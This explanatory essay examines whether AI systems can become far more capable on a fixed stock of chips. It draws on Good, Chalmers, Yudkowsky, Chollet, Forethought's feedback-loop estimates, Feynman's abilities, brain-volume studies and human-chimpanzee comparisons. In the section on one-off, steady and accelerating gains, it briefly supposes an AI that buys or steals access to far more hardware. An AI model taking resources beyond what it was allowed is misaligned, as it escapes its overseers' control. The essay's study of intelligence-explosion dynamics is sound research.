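# Whether AI can become much more capable without more computing power

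## What it means to become more capable without more compute

An AI system becomes more capable without more computing power when better methods, code or data let the same chips produce a better result. Researchers call computing power "compute", meaning the amount of calculation available or used. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) or in chips and how long they run. AI developers have bought more and more compute, which accounts for part of their systems' progress. It is unclear how much progress would continue if they stopped buying more, and whether those improvements could help produce further ones.

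The answer matters mainly because it affects how soon large changes could arrive. Chip factories and power plants take years to build. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months. Refining an existing one takes much less time. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) add in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a developer can use an improved system for further research almost immediately. If better software alone can make AI much more capable, large changes could happen on chips already in data centres. The answer also matters to researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that assesses the risks of frontier AI development, because they forecast how capable future systems will be and want to know whether to expect progress to accelerate.

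### I. J. Good's argument

The idea that AI could build better AI is older than any system able to try it. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, gave it its best-known form. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned in four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
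2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Most terms in this literature were used by only one writer. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham (2026) found that "intelligence explosion" is one of the few that later writers took up.

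The fourth step doesn't follow from the first three alone, because an explosion requires the process to repeat, with a large enough gain each time. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument as a sequence in which each AI system creates a significantly more intelligent successor. The sequence depends on what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He also showed how the thesis might fail. A 10% gain in intelligence might yield only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even if this continued forever, intelligence would level off about 21% above the starting point, so each generation would improve on the last without causing an explosion.

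Good also left open whether each better machine needs more hardware, and his remarks point both ways. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined teaching a machine how it was built and then asking it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". "More economical" suggests more intelligence from the same equipment, while "larger" suggests more equipment. He supposed that a machine that would not design its own replacement might improve itself by growing. But he guessed that moving from the machine equivalent of an ordinary baby to that of the infant Newton would add only a small percentage to the cost. By 1965 he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he declined to guess what principles its successors would work on.

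So the argument is consistent both with every generation running on the same chips and with every generation needing ten times as many. In the second case, the chain can move no faster than people or robots can build factories. Chalmers's version also leaves the question open, because his conclusion holds only in the absence of "defeaters", circumstances that stop a system from using its capacities. He remarked that a lack of resources could count either as a defeater or as proof that the capacity was never there. He did separate the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which AI systems design faster processors, think faster as a result, and so design the next processors sooner. Each round of that loop requires new hardware.

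### Training, running and experimenting

To apply Good's question to present-day AI, we need to know what the computing power is used for. A language model is a neural network, which is a very long list of numbers called weights, with rules for combining them with an input. During training, a computer uses the network to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, compares the prediction with the actual token, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers then train the model further on chosen examples and on tasks with checkable answers, which is called post-training. To run the finished model, a computer uses the weights, without changing them, to produce an answer one token at a time.

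*Training compute* is the computation used to produce a model. *Inference compute* is the computation used to run it, whether to answer customers or to do research for the laboratory that built it. The research use could become very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that is a researcher's daily output, 10 trillion tokens would match the daily output of about 20 million researchers, though the estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. It also assumes that AI systems have expert-level research ability, that they need no more compute to run than today's systems, and that every available chip is used for research.

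*Experiment compute* is the computing power a laboratory uses to test ideas before a main training run. It is large, but popular accounts tend to leave it out. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) describe the final run as the last step of a long and expensive exploration. Before it, companies try ideas at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, OpenAI's largest compute expense in 2024 was $3 billion for training. Inference cost $1.8 billion, and research compute, a cost spread over several years, came to another $1 billion. The training figure covers much more than the models that the public saw, and Epoch AI concludes that experiments took up most of OpenAI's compute that year.

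*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, treats each of the three inputs as a separate possible bottleneck on progress. How much each one limits progress depends on how strongly the inputs complement each other. If good research ideas are of little use until someone tests them on many chips, a million extra AI researchers with no extra chips for experiments would achieve much less than their number suggests.

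### Three readings of the claim

"Without more compute" can mean at least three things, according to what stays fixed.

People can get better results from the same trained model without changing its weights. They can write clearer instructions, connect it to tools such as a search engine, or build a program that checks its answers and has it try again. None of this takes training compute, but it may take much more inference compute. For example, a model that drafts three answers and keeps the best does about three times the arithmetic. A fair test of this kind of improvement therefore has to hold inference compute fixed as well as training compute.

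*A new model performs better with the same training compute.* The developer trains a model from scratch with better data or a better method, using no more FLOP than before. The comparison is clean, but it covers only the training run and leaves out the experiments that uncovered the better method, which may have used more compute than the run itself.

*A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips keeps improving its models.* This is the most demanding reading, because the limit covers training, inference and experiments together. The laboratory may move chips between these uses, but a chip running an AI researcher can't test ideas at the same time. This is also the only one of the three readings on which Good's explosion could happen without new hardware, because the explosion requires repeated improvement. A better way to use one model, or a way to train the next with less compute, is a single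 improvement.

### Effective compute

All three readings require a way to measure gains made without adding chips. *Algorithmic progress*, also called software progress, is any change in methods, code or data that gives the same result with less compute, or a better result with the same compute. *Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it.

Suppose a company trains a model in 100 days on 1,000 chips, and its engineers then find a method that needs a quarter of the compute. They can train an equally good model in 25 days, or they can train for the full 100 days and get as much out of 1,000 chips as the old method would have gotten out of 4,000. The company's effective compute for this job has quadrupled, although it still owns 1,000 chips.

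The qualifier "for this job" matters because a training method that uses less compute does not by itself reduce the compute needed to run the finished model. According to Chan and colleagues, more efficient training lets a laboratory build a more capable system on the same chips, while more efficient inference lets it run more copies of a system it already has. A figure such as "worth 4,000 chips" also assumes that the old method would have reached the same result with enough hardware, so it means little when the new method does something the old one could not do at any scale.

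The difference between efficiency and capability also matters in theories of self-improvement. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by Toby Ord, points out that many recent models define AI labour as compute multiplied by efficiency. If compute is fixed, rising efficiency then produces more researchers of the same quality, which Ord would rather call a labour explosion than an intelligence explosion. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a self-sustaining process on fixed chips needs gains in both efficiency and capability. With efficiency gains alone, the AI researchers multiply until the tasks they cannot do limit progress. Capability gains let them take on more tasks, but without efficiency gains the same chips are spread more thinly over the work.

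### One-off, steady and accelerating gains

A fourfold gain is impressive, and it may also be the last. What matters for an explosion is the pattern of gains over time.

A one-off gain makes the 1,000 chips equivalent to 4,000, with no further growth. In a steady stream, researchers keep finding improvements at an even rate. If effective compute doubles every twelve months, the chips are equivalent to 2,000 after a year and 8,000 after three. This growth is exponential and multiplies effective compute by about a thousand over a decade, but each doubling takes as long as the last. In an accelerating stream, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first takes twelve months and each later one takes three-quarters as long as its predecessor, the second takes nine months, the third just under seven and the fourth about five. The fifth is complete after about 37 months, when the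 steady stream has completed three.

A series of self-improvements is an intelligence explosion only if it accelerates. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) recast Good's thesis as a question about how much further improvement a system gets from using each improvement to improve itself again. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the number k from nuclear physics, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a reactor gives rise to. If k is below one, the reaction dies away, and he called the AI equivalent an "intelligence fizzle". If k is slightly above one, the equivalent is "intelligence combustion", exponential growth of the kind the world economy has shown for decades. If k is far above one, the equivalent is an intelligence explosion. In Yudkowsky's explosion scenario, the AI system needs no new chip factories, but it may either rewrite its own software or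 buy or steal access to far more hardware. Only rewriting its software would count as progress on fixed chips.

When a laboratory first hands its research to AI systems, its pace will probably jump because the workforce has grown, which is easy to confuse with acceleration. Forethought notes that progress may slow down again afterwards if the feedback is too weak. A laboratory that goes from one doubling a year to four, and then stays at four, has had a one-off gain in speed. For a software intelligence explosion, the pace has to keep rising with no growth in compute or in the number of human researchers. Chan and colleagues also require the acceleration to be large enough to squeeze years of advances into months or less. Whether it would be depends largely on how fast good ideas get harder to find, which economists summarise in a disputed number called r, the returns to research effort.

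### Software feedback and hardware feedback

Any acceleration of this sort would come from AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then help further. This feedback is usually called recursive self-improvement, and better software is only one way it can happen. Forethought distinguishes three such feedback loops and makes rough guesses about how strong each is and how far it could go.

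| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay in each round | Chance that the loop alone sustains acceleration | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, post-training, data, use of compute at run time | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | About 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | The design and quality of chips | Many months to refit factories and print new chips | About 65% | About 10⁶ times |
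| Chip production | The number of chips, with robots building and running the factories | Years to build new factories | About 80% | About 10⁵ times, with energy captured on Earth |

Only the software loop can run while the stock of chips stays fixed. A better chip design may not need a new factory, but it has no effect until a factory makes the chips, which then add to the laboratory's physical compute. The software loop also has the shortest delay in the table, so it is the most likely to take people by surprise, but Forethought thinks it is the least likely to sustain itself. Forethought estimates that adding chip technology to software raises the odds of acceleration to about 75%, and that adding chip production raises them to about 90%, so an explosion could still happen, more slowly, if software alone fell short. These estimates are judgements that set aside human obstacles such as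 regulation and war, and Forethought calls them very rough.

An explosion in software alone would give power to whoever already had the most AI chips and the best algorithms, most likely companies in the United States. If the explosion also needed new chips, the countries that help make them, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, would gain some power too.

### Where the evidence lies

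The evidence for the three readings comes from different sources. Two cases are mostly about getting more from a program or a trained model. Chess enthusiasts can run old and new programs on the same computer, which holds the available computing power fixed, though the program changes. GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, two OpenAI models, provide evidence about gains from outside the main training run. OpenAI had raised training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation of GPT, but Epoch AI describes GPT-5 as an exception.

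Two kinds of direct evidence help show whether a new model can do better with the same training compute. Language models need less and less compute to reach a given result, and people and AI systems have competed to shorten a training run on fixed chips. Biology offers looser analogies. Richard Feynman and other people show how much performance varies among brains of broadly similar size, and comparing the human brain with the chimpanzee's and with language models hints at how much room for improvement remains.

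The hard case is a fixed stock of chips, where the evidence comes mainly from models of a laboratory staffed by automated researchers. Some of this work is about whether their discoveries would outpace the growing difficulty of making new ones. Other work is about whether they could run enough experiments to make those discoveries without new chips.

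## Richard Feynman and the differences between human minds

People differ greatly in what their minds can do, although their brains have the same basic design, take up similar volumes and run on about 20 watts each. They therefore offer a rough natural test of how much ability can vary while processing power stays about the same. The American physicist Richard Feynman (1918–1988) is a striking case. He shared the 1965 Nobel Prize in Physics for his part in quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact. The argument from his example runs:

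1. Feynman's brain had the same basic design as other people's and ran on similar power.
2. He did physics that almost nobody else could do.
3. So one mind can be far more able than another without having much more processing power.
4. Whatever made the difference in Feynman's case probably has a counterpart in AI systems, such as a better method or a better arrangement of the same parts.
5. So an AI system could become far more capable without more compute.

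Feynman had no more years to learn than his classmates did, so in AI terms he resembles a new model that does better with the same training compute.

A puzzle from Feynman's schooldays shows how a better method can replace calculation. He captained his school's team in a New York algebra league, where the problems took too long to solve by routine methods, so competitors had to find shortcuts. In one problem, a rower heading upstream at 4¼ miles per hour through the water, against a current of 3 miles per hour, loses a hat overboard, notices 45 minutes later and turns round. Competitors had to work out how long the rower would take to get back to the hat.

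By the routine method, the boat has moved 0.94 miles upstream and the hat has drifted 2.25 miles downstream, so they are 3.19 miles apart. The boat now gains on the hat at 4¼ miles per hour and reaches it in 45 minutes. The shortcut is to ignore the river banks and picture the water as still. The boat moved away from the hat for 45 minutes, so it needs 45 minutes to return. This gives the same answer with almost no arithmetic.

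We can't tell from Feynman's achievements how large the gap in ability was. Science rewards whoever makes a discovery first, so a small advantage can make a large difference to someone's record. If the bar in a high-jump final is at 2.30 metres, an athlete who can jump 2.31 beats one who can jump 2.29. "Almost nobody" is still accurate, although Julian Schwinger and Sin-Itiro Tomonaga reached equivalent theories by other routes and shared the Nobel Prize with him.

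### A reported IQ of 125

Feynman's IQ has also been used to argue against an intelligence explosion. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, made the argument in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". In a passage quoted by the online magazine Mind Matters (2018), he wrote that IQ stops predicting scientific impact above a certain point. He saw no evidence that someone with an IQ of 170 is more likely to make a great impact than someone with an IQ of 130. His examples were Feynman, with a reported 126, and James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, with 124. He noted that many mediocre scientists score just as high. If he is right, a more intelligent AI system might be little better than its predecessor at solving hard problems, including building its own successor.

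The evidence for Feynman's IQ score of 125 is thin. In *What was Richard Feynman's IQ*, the psychologist Russell Warne traces it to one line in James Gleick's 1992 biography. Warne, chief scientist at a company that sells intelligence tests, says this is the only IQ score ever reported for Feynman. It came from a group test at his school in the early 1930s, when he was about 15, though Gleick gives neither the date nor the name of the test.

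His results in mathematics were much less ordinary. In his last year at school he won a championship open to all New York City schools, and he came first in the 1939 Putnam competition, a notoriously difficult mathematics contest for university students. According to the physicist Stephen Hsu in *Psychology Today* (2011), Feynman won the Putnam by a large margin, after joining his university's team at short notice and without preparing. Feynman also reportedly had the highest marks on record in Princeton's graduate entrance examinations in mathematics and physics. Hsu suspects that the school test emphasised verbal ability and that Feynman's talents were lopsided.

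On the modern scale, where the average is 100 and the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is 15, a score of 125 is in about the top 5%. Any single test has some random error, about nine points either way for a test with a good reliability of 0.9. That could turn a true 134 into a 125, but not a true 160. Someone with a true 160 could still score 125 on a test with too few hard questions to separate very able pupils from merely able ones, or on a test made up mostly of vocabulary. School tests of the time also often calculated IQ by dividing a child's "mental age" by actual age, which makes scores hard to compare with modern ones. Feynman's 125 shows that he did well on whatever the test covered, but his competition results are much better evidence of his mathematical ability.

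Even if both scores were accurate, they would not show that IQ stops mattering. Chollet estimated that about 50,000 living people have an IQ of 170 or more. On the standard IQ curve, about 8% of people score between 120 and 135, which was roughly 600 million people when he wrote, or 12,000 times as many. If each person in the top group were a thousand times more likely to make a great discovery, the lower group would still make twelve times as many discoveries. So famous scientists with scores in the 120s would not be surprising, whether or not a higher IQ helps.

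### Chollet's wider argument and Yudkowsky's reply

Chollet had a broader reason for doubting that better brains alone would lead to an intelligence explosion. He argued that if the brain alone determined what a person could achieve, the people with the highest IQs would solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable and take over the world, but they don't. He concluded that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, a culture and its tools as much as on a brain. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read and would have met few intellectual challenges. On this view, our surroundings limit us more than our brains do, and they would also limit a superhuman AI system placed in them.

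Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit he co-founded, published the reply. Yudkowsky argued that we can learn little about the limits of possible minds from the most able humans, because people are so alike. Einstein's brain, for example, was not 100 times larger than anyone else's, or 10,000 times faster.

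Einstein also could not have had much mental machinery that other people lack. Suppose that a new ability needs ten genes working together, and that half the population carries each gene. Only about one person in a thousand will have all ten, since (½)¹⁰ = 1/1,024. The full set is too rare for natural selection to favour the separate genes strongly. Complex machinery therefore has to be almost universal in a species that reproduces sexually, although an individual may occasionally lack a part. Yudkowsky compares people to cars of the same make and model, with the same engine and slightly different trim.

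The range of human ability therefore sets no upper limit on AI. Humans reached the Moon even though the cleverest chimpanzee could not. Yudkowsky's other example is AlphaGo Zero, a program built by the AI company DeepMind to play the board game Go. It learned by playing against itself, without studying human games, and after three days it was far better than any human.

This is a good answer to Chollet, but it gives less support to the claim that AI can improve on fixed compute. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine a mind with a brain 100 times the size of the mathematician John von Neumann's that thinks a million times faster. Both advantages would take more hardware. AlphaGo Zero shows that a program can surpass people, but it played millions of games on specialised chips, so it doesn't show that a program can do this with only as much computing power as a human brain.

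The two also disagreed about whether researchers' brains limit the pace of AI research. Chollet wrote that they had never done so significantly. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but still run their experiments on ordinary computers, and guessed that progress might be 50 times faster. If the researchers stayed the same and their processors became 1,000 times faster, he expected progress to speed up by a factor of five at most. He also cited Garry Kasparov's win over thousands of chess players who chose their moves together as a sign that numbers don't easily make up for talent. Yudkowsky's examples suggest that better thinking matters more than better chips, but his two speed-up figures are guesses.

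### Brain volume and test scores

To study how similar the hardware is between people, researchers can measure the volume of living brains with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and compare it with test scores. None of these measurements are of Feynman's brain, so they show only what to expect of someone like him.

Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 86 studies with more than 26,000 participants. They found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that one perfectly predicts the other. They repeated the analysis with many reasonable choices about which studies to include and how to combine them. Most results were in the mid-0.20s, and the full range was 0.10 to 0.37. These estimates may be slightly too high, because researchers are more likely to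 report a strong relation than a weak one.

The largest single dataset comes from UK Biobank, a British health study of people in middle and old age. In *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019) used four tests to estimate general intelligence, the ability that different mental tests have in common. They found a correlation of 0.276 with brain volume. Earlier work with UK Biobank data had found a correlation below 0.2, but it used only one test, which gave people two minutes to answer 13 questions. A short test measures intelligence less accurately, which weakens the correlation.

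| Estimate | People | Correlation of brain volume with test scores |
|---|---|---|
| First meta-analysis (2005) | 1,530 | 0.33 |
| Second meta-analysis (2015) | 6,778 | 0.24 |
| Reanalysis of healthy adults from the second | 1,758 | 0.31 |
| Pietschnig and colleagues | over 26,000 | 0.24 |
| UK Biobank, one test | 13,608 | 0.19 |
| UK Biobank, four tests (Cox and colleagues) | 18,426 | 0.276 |

The reanalysis of the data on healthy adults suggested that the correlation would be about 0.40 with the best intelligence tests, so the true figure is still in dispute. But every estimate in the table leaves most of the difference between people unexplained. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two quantities have in common, so a correlation of 0.24 means that brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores.

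A person whose score is four standard deviations above average has an IQ of 160, which about one person in 30,000 reaches. With a correlation of 0.24, that person's expected brain volume is 0.24 × 4 = 0.96 standard deviations above average. In UK Biobank the average volume was 1,168 cubic centimetres and the standard deviation was 111, so the expected difference is about 107 cubic centimetres, or 9%. Individuals vary enough that about one in six people with such a score would have a smaller brain than average. Even if the correlation were 0.40, the expected difference would be only 15%. These calculations assume that the relation stays the same at very high scores, where there are few people to check.

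Men and women also differ in average brain volume, by about 1.4 standard deviations according to Cox and colleagues. That is more than the difference expected between a person with an IQ of 160 and a person of average IQ, yet men and women differ little or not at all in average intelligence.

### Why volume is a poor measure of compute

Brains of similar volume may differ in processing power. The nearest thing to compute in a brain would be the number of signals its neurons exchange and process in a given time, which depends on how many neurons there are, how they connect, how often they fire and how fast the signals travel. *Beyond a bigger brain* (2015) notes that people with larger brains tend to have more neurons, but Cox and colleagues consider it unclear whether brain size can be used as a proxy for the number of neurons.

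Other features of the brain explain some of the variation in intelligence that volume doesn't. *Beyond a bigger brain* combined several measurements, including the condition of the white matter, which carries signals between regions. Together they accounted for up to 21% of the variation in general intelligence among 672 people aged about 73, compared with about 12% for volume alone. In UK Biobank, Cox and colleagues found that a similar combination accounted for only 13.6% in older participants and 5.4% in middle-aged ones. Part of the figure for older people may therefore reflect how well their brains have aged.

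The speed and directness of connections may matter too. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* describes a 2014 study by Emiliano Santarnecchi, in which people with shorter paths between brain regions tended to have higher IQs. In 2009 Edward Bullmore and his collaborators tested 29 people and found that those whose brain regions communicated most directly and quickly had the best working memory. In a computer, faster links between processors would count as better hardware, and Feynman could have had a similar advantage in a brain of average size.

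Energy limits how large the advantage could be. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest. A brain that did ten times as much processing in the same way would need about twice as much energy as the whole resting body uses now. Faster wiring also uses more energy. Scientific American reports that doubling the width of an axon, the long fibre that carries a neuron's signals, doubles its energy use but makes the signals only about 40% faster. So people probably differ in processing power, but by much less than a factor of ten.

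It is harder to tell which differences are hardware and which are software, because a brain learns by changing its own connections, while a computer's chips stay the same when it runs a new program. Short paths between brain regions could come from genes, years of study or both.

Differences in practice also make the comparison less fair. A person who does physics for three hours a day has spent about 22,000 hours on it after 20 years. Someone who took one school course may have spent 200. Their brains have done similar amounts of processing in total, but the physicist's has done about 100 times as much on physics. Much of the gap between Feynman and an average adult therefore comes from what each brain trained on. It is fairer to compare him with other professional physicists, who had similar education and practice. That gap is smaller, but it best supports the argument because training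 explains less of it.

### Grace's broken machines

Even if Feynman's hardware was ordinary, we may learn little from his example about how easy it is to improve a mind. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Katja Grace (2015) addresses a related argument that because human brains are nearly identical, AI should pass from the level of the least able person to that of the most able almost at once. She replies that the most able people may have better copies of the same brain design, rather than a better design.

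Grace imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some reach hundreds of miles per hour and others barely move. The slow ones are slow because something in them has broken. A mechanic could repair a leaking fuel tank in an afternoon because the rest of the rocket car already exists. An amateur building a car from scratch has no rocket car to repair, and so shouldn't conclude from the yard that the car will soon be very fast once it can crawl. She adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, and nobody thinks this similarity makes a living brain easy to design.

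Faults are to be expected because every generation brings new mutations, and most of those that affect the brain make it work slightly worse. Natural selection removes them slowly, so a population always carries some harmful mutations, which biologists call its mutational load. Suppose that a harmful mutation arises in one of every 100,000 copies of a gene, and that carriers have 1% fewer surviving children. The mutation will become more common until selection removes it as fast as it arises, which happens when about one copy in 1,000 has it. That balance depends on the mutation rate and the strength of selection, not on how hard it would be to design a better brain. As Grace points out, people would therefore vary in intelligence whether improving the design was easy or nearly impossible.

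The difference between Feynman and an average person may not be evidence that new AI systems can become much more capable on the same chips. Suppose a bug scrambles a tenth of a model's training data. An engineer who fixes it may get a much better model from the same chips, but can't fix the same bug twice. If Feynman's brain similarly had fewer faults than an average person's, the difference shows how much a good design loses when parts of it go wrong, not that many better designs are within reach.

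One reader asked Grace whether AI developers might quickly produce better copies of the same design. She doubted it, because the leading AI system is the best anyone has managed to build, and it would be strange if so much effort had produced an excellent design that existed only in broken copies. Her argument depends on harmful mutations causing much of the variation in human intelligence, which she presents as a serious possibility. She says that knowing more about the causes of this variation could support a stronger conclusion.

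### Common genetic variants and room above the best human

Stephen Hsu's work on the genetics of intelligence suggests that human intelligence may have a great deal of room for improvement. He starts from common genetic variants, small differences in DNA that many people carry. If thousands of them each raise or lower intelligence slightly, nobody will have inherited all the favourable ones. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), published on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander cites Hsu's estimate that genetic engineering, taken as far as it can go, could produce people 100 standard deviations above average in intelligence.

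A simplified case shows how such a large number can arise. If 10,000 variants had equal effects and each had a 50% chance of being favourable, an average person would have 5,000 favourable ones. The standard deviation would be 50, as it is for the number of heads in 10,000 coin tosses. Even someone four standard deviations above average would have only 5,200, while a person with all 10,000 would be 100 standard deviations above average.

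Harmful mutations lead to a similar result. Suppose that an average person carries 1,000 of them, scattered at random and equally harmful. The standard deviation is then about 32, so someone four standard deviations below that average still carries more than 870. Grace's objection that human differences come from faults weakens the inference from Feynman to new and better designs. But even if she is right, even the most able person could still be far below what the human design allows.

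These calculations all assume that small effects keep adding up far beyond anything observed. Alexander compares Hsu's figure to a nutritional supplement that makes people five light years tall. He translates Hsu's 100 standard deviations into an IQ of about 1,000, although the correct conversion is 1,600. Neither number means much, because IQ ranks people against other people and nobody is at that level.

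Hsu's argument also doesn't hold compute fixed. Some of the favourable variants may work by making brains larger or making them use more energy. If the correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence held at the extreme, a person 100 standard deviations above average in intelligence would have a brain more than three times the normal volume. This isn't a forecast, but it shows that selecting for intelligence could also select for more hardware. The genetic evidence makes it plausible that minds could surpass the best human, but we don't know how much of the gain would come without extra processing.

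### How wide is the human range?

The case for large gains at fixed compute also depends on how far apart Feynman and an average person are. IQ can't settle this, because it ranks people without measuring the distances between them. Yudkowsky has argued that the distance is tiny compared with the one between a mouse and a chimpanzee, and that people exaggerate it because they are used to comparing themselves with each other. Alexander found this convincing until he saw Grace's evidence that computers had taken decades to get from mediocre to outstanding human performance in many fields. That is hard to explain if the human range is so narrow.

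Mutational load could explain why people vary, but Alexander thought it didn't explain how much they vary. He considered whether people differ in how much of their brain they can use for a given task. Catching a ball takes a great deal of fast calculation, and almost anyone can do it, yet most people can't multiply two-digit numbers in their heads. He compared this to a child whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only one game. She needs a calculator, so she builds a very slow one out of blocks inside the game. People with a gift for chess or arithmetic may have found a way to use more of their brain for those tasks.

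This explanation would help the fixed-compute argument most, because the processing power would already be there and the gain would come from directing it at the right problem, much as better instructions can bring out abilities that a trained language model already has. Alexander objected that people also vary widely at driving, which relies on the kind of vision and movement that brains evolved to handle. Another possibility was that computers are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, but he found it odd that the average should so often land within the human range.

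Alexander ended up taking seriously the idea that the human range is enormous, and that Einstein may be as far above an average person as an average person is above a mouse. He used brain size as a rough check. In one sample of 46 men, brain volumes ran from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzees' brains are between 275 and 500. He called the spread among the men about equal to the gap between the smallest of their brains and a chimpanzee's. This somewhat overstates the spread, which by his own figures is 450 cubic centimetres, while the gap is at least 550. He also pointed out that most harmful mutations would make a brain less efficient without making it smaller, in which case volume understates how much people differ. He offered this tentatively, as the best explanation he could think of.

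If the range is wide, AI systems improving at a steady pace would spend a long time inside it. Feynman would also be stronger evidence that brains with similar processing power can differ enormously. But Alexander saw a more worrying implication. Evolution produced human intelligence quickly, so once intelligence reaches a certain level, just "adding more inputs" may increase it a great deal. For an AI developer, more inputs would usually mean more compute.

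### From one able mind to the next

An intelligence explosion would need capable minds to produce even more capable ones. Feynman couldn't redesign or copy his brain, but he could pass on his methods. The best known are Feynman diagrams, simple drawings that each stand for part of a long calculation. The diagrams made slow, error-prone calculations easier for other physicists, including those who could never have invented the method. Those physicists became much more capable without any more processing power.

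It didn't set off an acceleration in physics. Chollet judged that the subject advanced about as far between 1950 and 2000 as it had in the previous 50 years. Yudkowsky, replying for MIRI, broadly accepts this picture of recent science, though he blames human bureaucracy and allows that physics may be running out of easy discoveries. Better methods helped physicists in their work, but they didn't give the next generation better brains. An AI laboratory can copy its best system and use it to help design the next one, so we can't infer from the human record whether its gains would compound.

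## The human brain compared with the chimpanzee's and with language models

Chimpanzees are among our closest living relatives, and their brains have the same basic plan as ours. People have about three times as many neurons and a longer childhood in which to learn, but the difference in ability is much larger. Some chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks, while people have built cities and computers. If a modest increase in neurons came with such a large increase in ability, better design may explain much of the gain, and AI developers might be able to make similar improvements using the chips they already have.

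The human brain is also a benchmark for AI. By the age of 30, a person can learn to practise medicine or run a company. On the usual estimates, the brain does much less computation in those 30 years than is now done to train a leading language model. This suggests that far more efficient ways of learning are possible.

### Why people can do more than chimpanzees

In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, attributed much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees to scale. He relied on the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who counts the neurons in brains and has described the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain. In Shulman's account, a human resembles a larger AI model that has had more training. If humans have three times as many neurons as chimpanzees and spend twice as long growing up, their brains do about six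 times as much calculation before adulthood.

Most animals would die too young to benefit from a long childhood spent learning. If a small mammal had a 50% chance of dying in any three-month period, only about one in 1,000 would survive a 30-month childhood, so almost none would live to use what they had learned. Our ancestors were large and long-lived, and Shulman thinks language and technology made learning more useful. Adults could teach children skills, and hunting and fire provided the energy for a bigger brain.

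Yudkowsky thinks that most of the difference lies in the brain's algorithms. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly. If a brain four times the size of an *Australopithecus* brain were enough to make a human, he argues, our ancestors would have got there much sooner. (*Australopithecus* was an early relative of ours with a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's.)

He also argues that better algorithms made larger brains more worthwhile. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%, and extra thinking were of little use, natural selection would favour a smaller brain that uses less energy. But our ancestors' brains grew. In the same way, people sometimes spend more on lighting when it becomes cheaper, because each lamp is better value. This is evidence that better algorithms are valuable, but not that they were enough on their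 own, since the brains running them also got larger.

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has studied neuroscience and AI, puts more weight on culture. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), he agrees with Shulman that our brains are ordinary primate brains, somewhat larger and trained for longer. But he thinks people without culture would be little smarter than apes. Most of what an animal learns dies with it, whereas language lets people build on what earlier generations learned. Cannell thinks this step can happen only once, and that AI systems can't repeat it because they already learn from human writing.

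Yudkowsky had considered a similar argument. He accepted that our ancestors may have crossed such a threshold but doubted that we are far beyond it. People pass on knowledge slowly, through speech and writing, while AI systems could copy complete skills from one to another. He allowed that this might add little, because going from no sharing to some could matter more than going from some to perfect sharing. But he pointed out that the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing had, which is hard to explain if the main benefit came all at once.

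### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Psychologists raised several chimpanzees in human homes during the twentieth century. The animals learned some words or signs but never approached a child's command of language. So culture can't explain most of the gap by itself, because it needs a brain that can absorb it. These cases don't show whether chimpanzee brains have too few neurons or the wrong design. Culture clearly matters as well. Shulman gives the example of Tasmania, where a small, isolated population lost some of its fishing techniques.

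Differences in brain size among people offer a rough test of whether scale explains the gap between humans and chimpanzees. If brain size has a correlation of about 0.25 with test scores, someone with a brain a third of the usual size would be nearly seven standard deviations below average in size but fewer than two below average in ability. That is an IQ of about 75, far above a chimpanzee's ability, so size alone seems too weak to explain the gap. But a trend among healthy adults may not hold for a brain that small, and language may require a minimum number of neurons.

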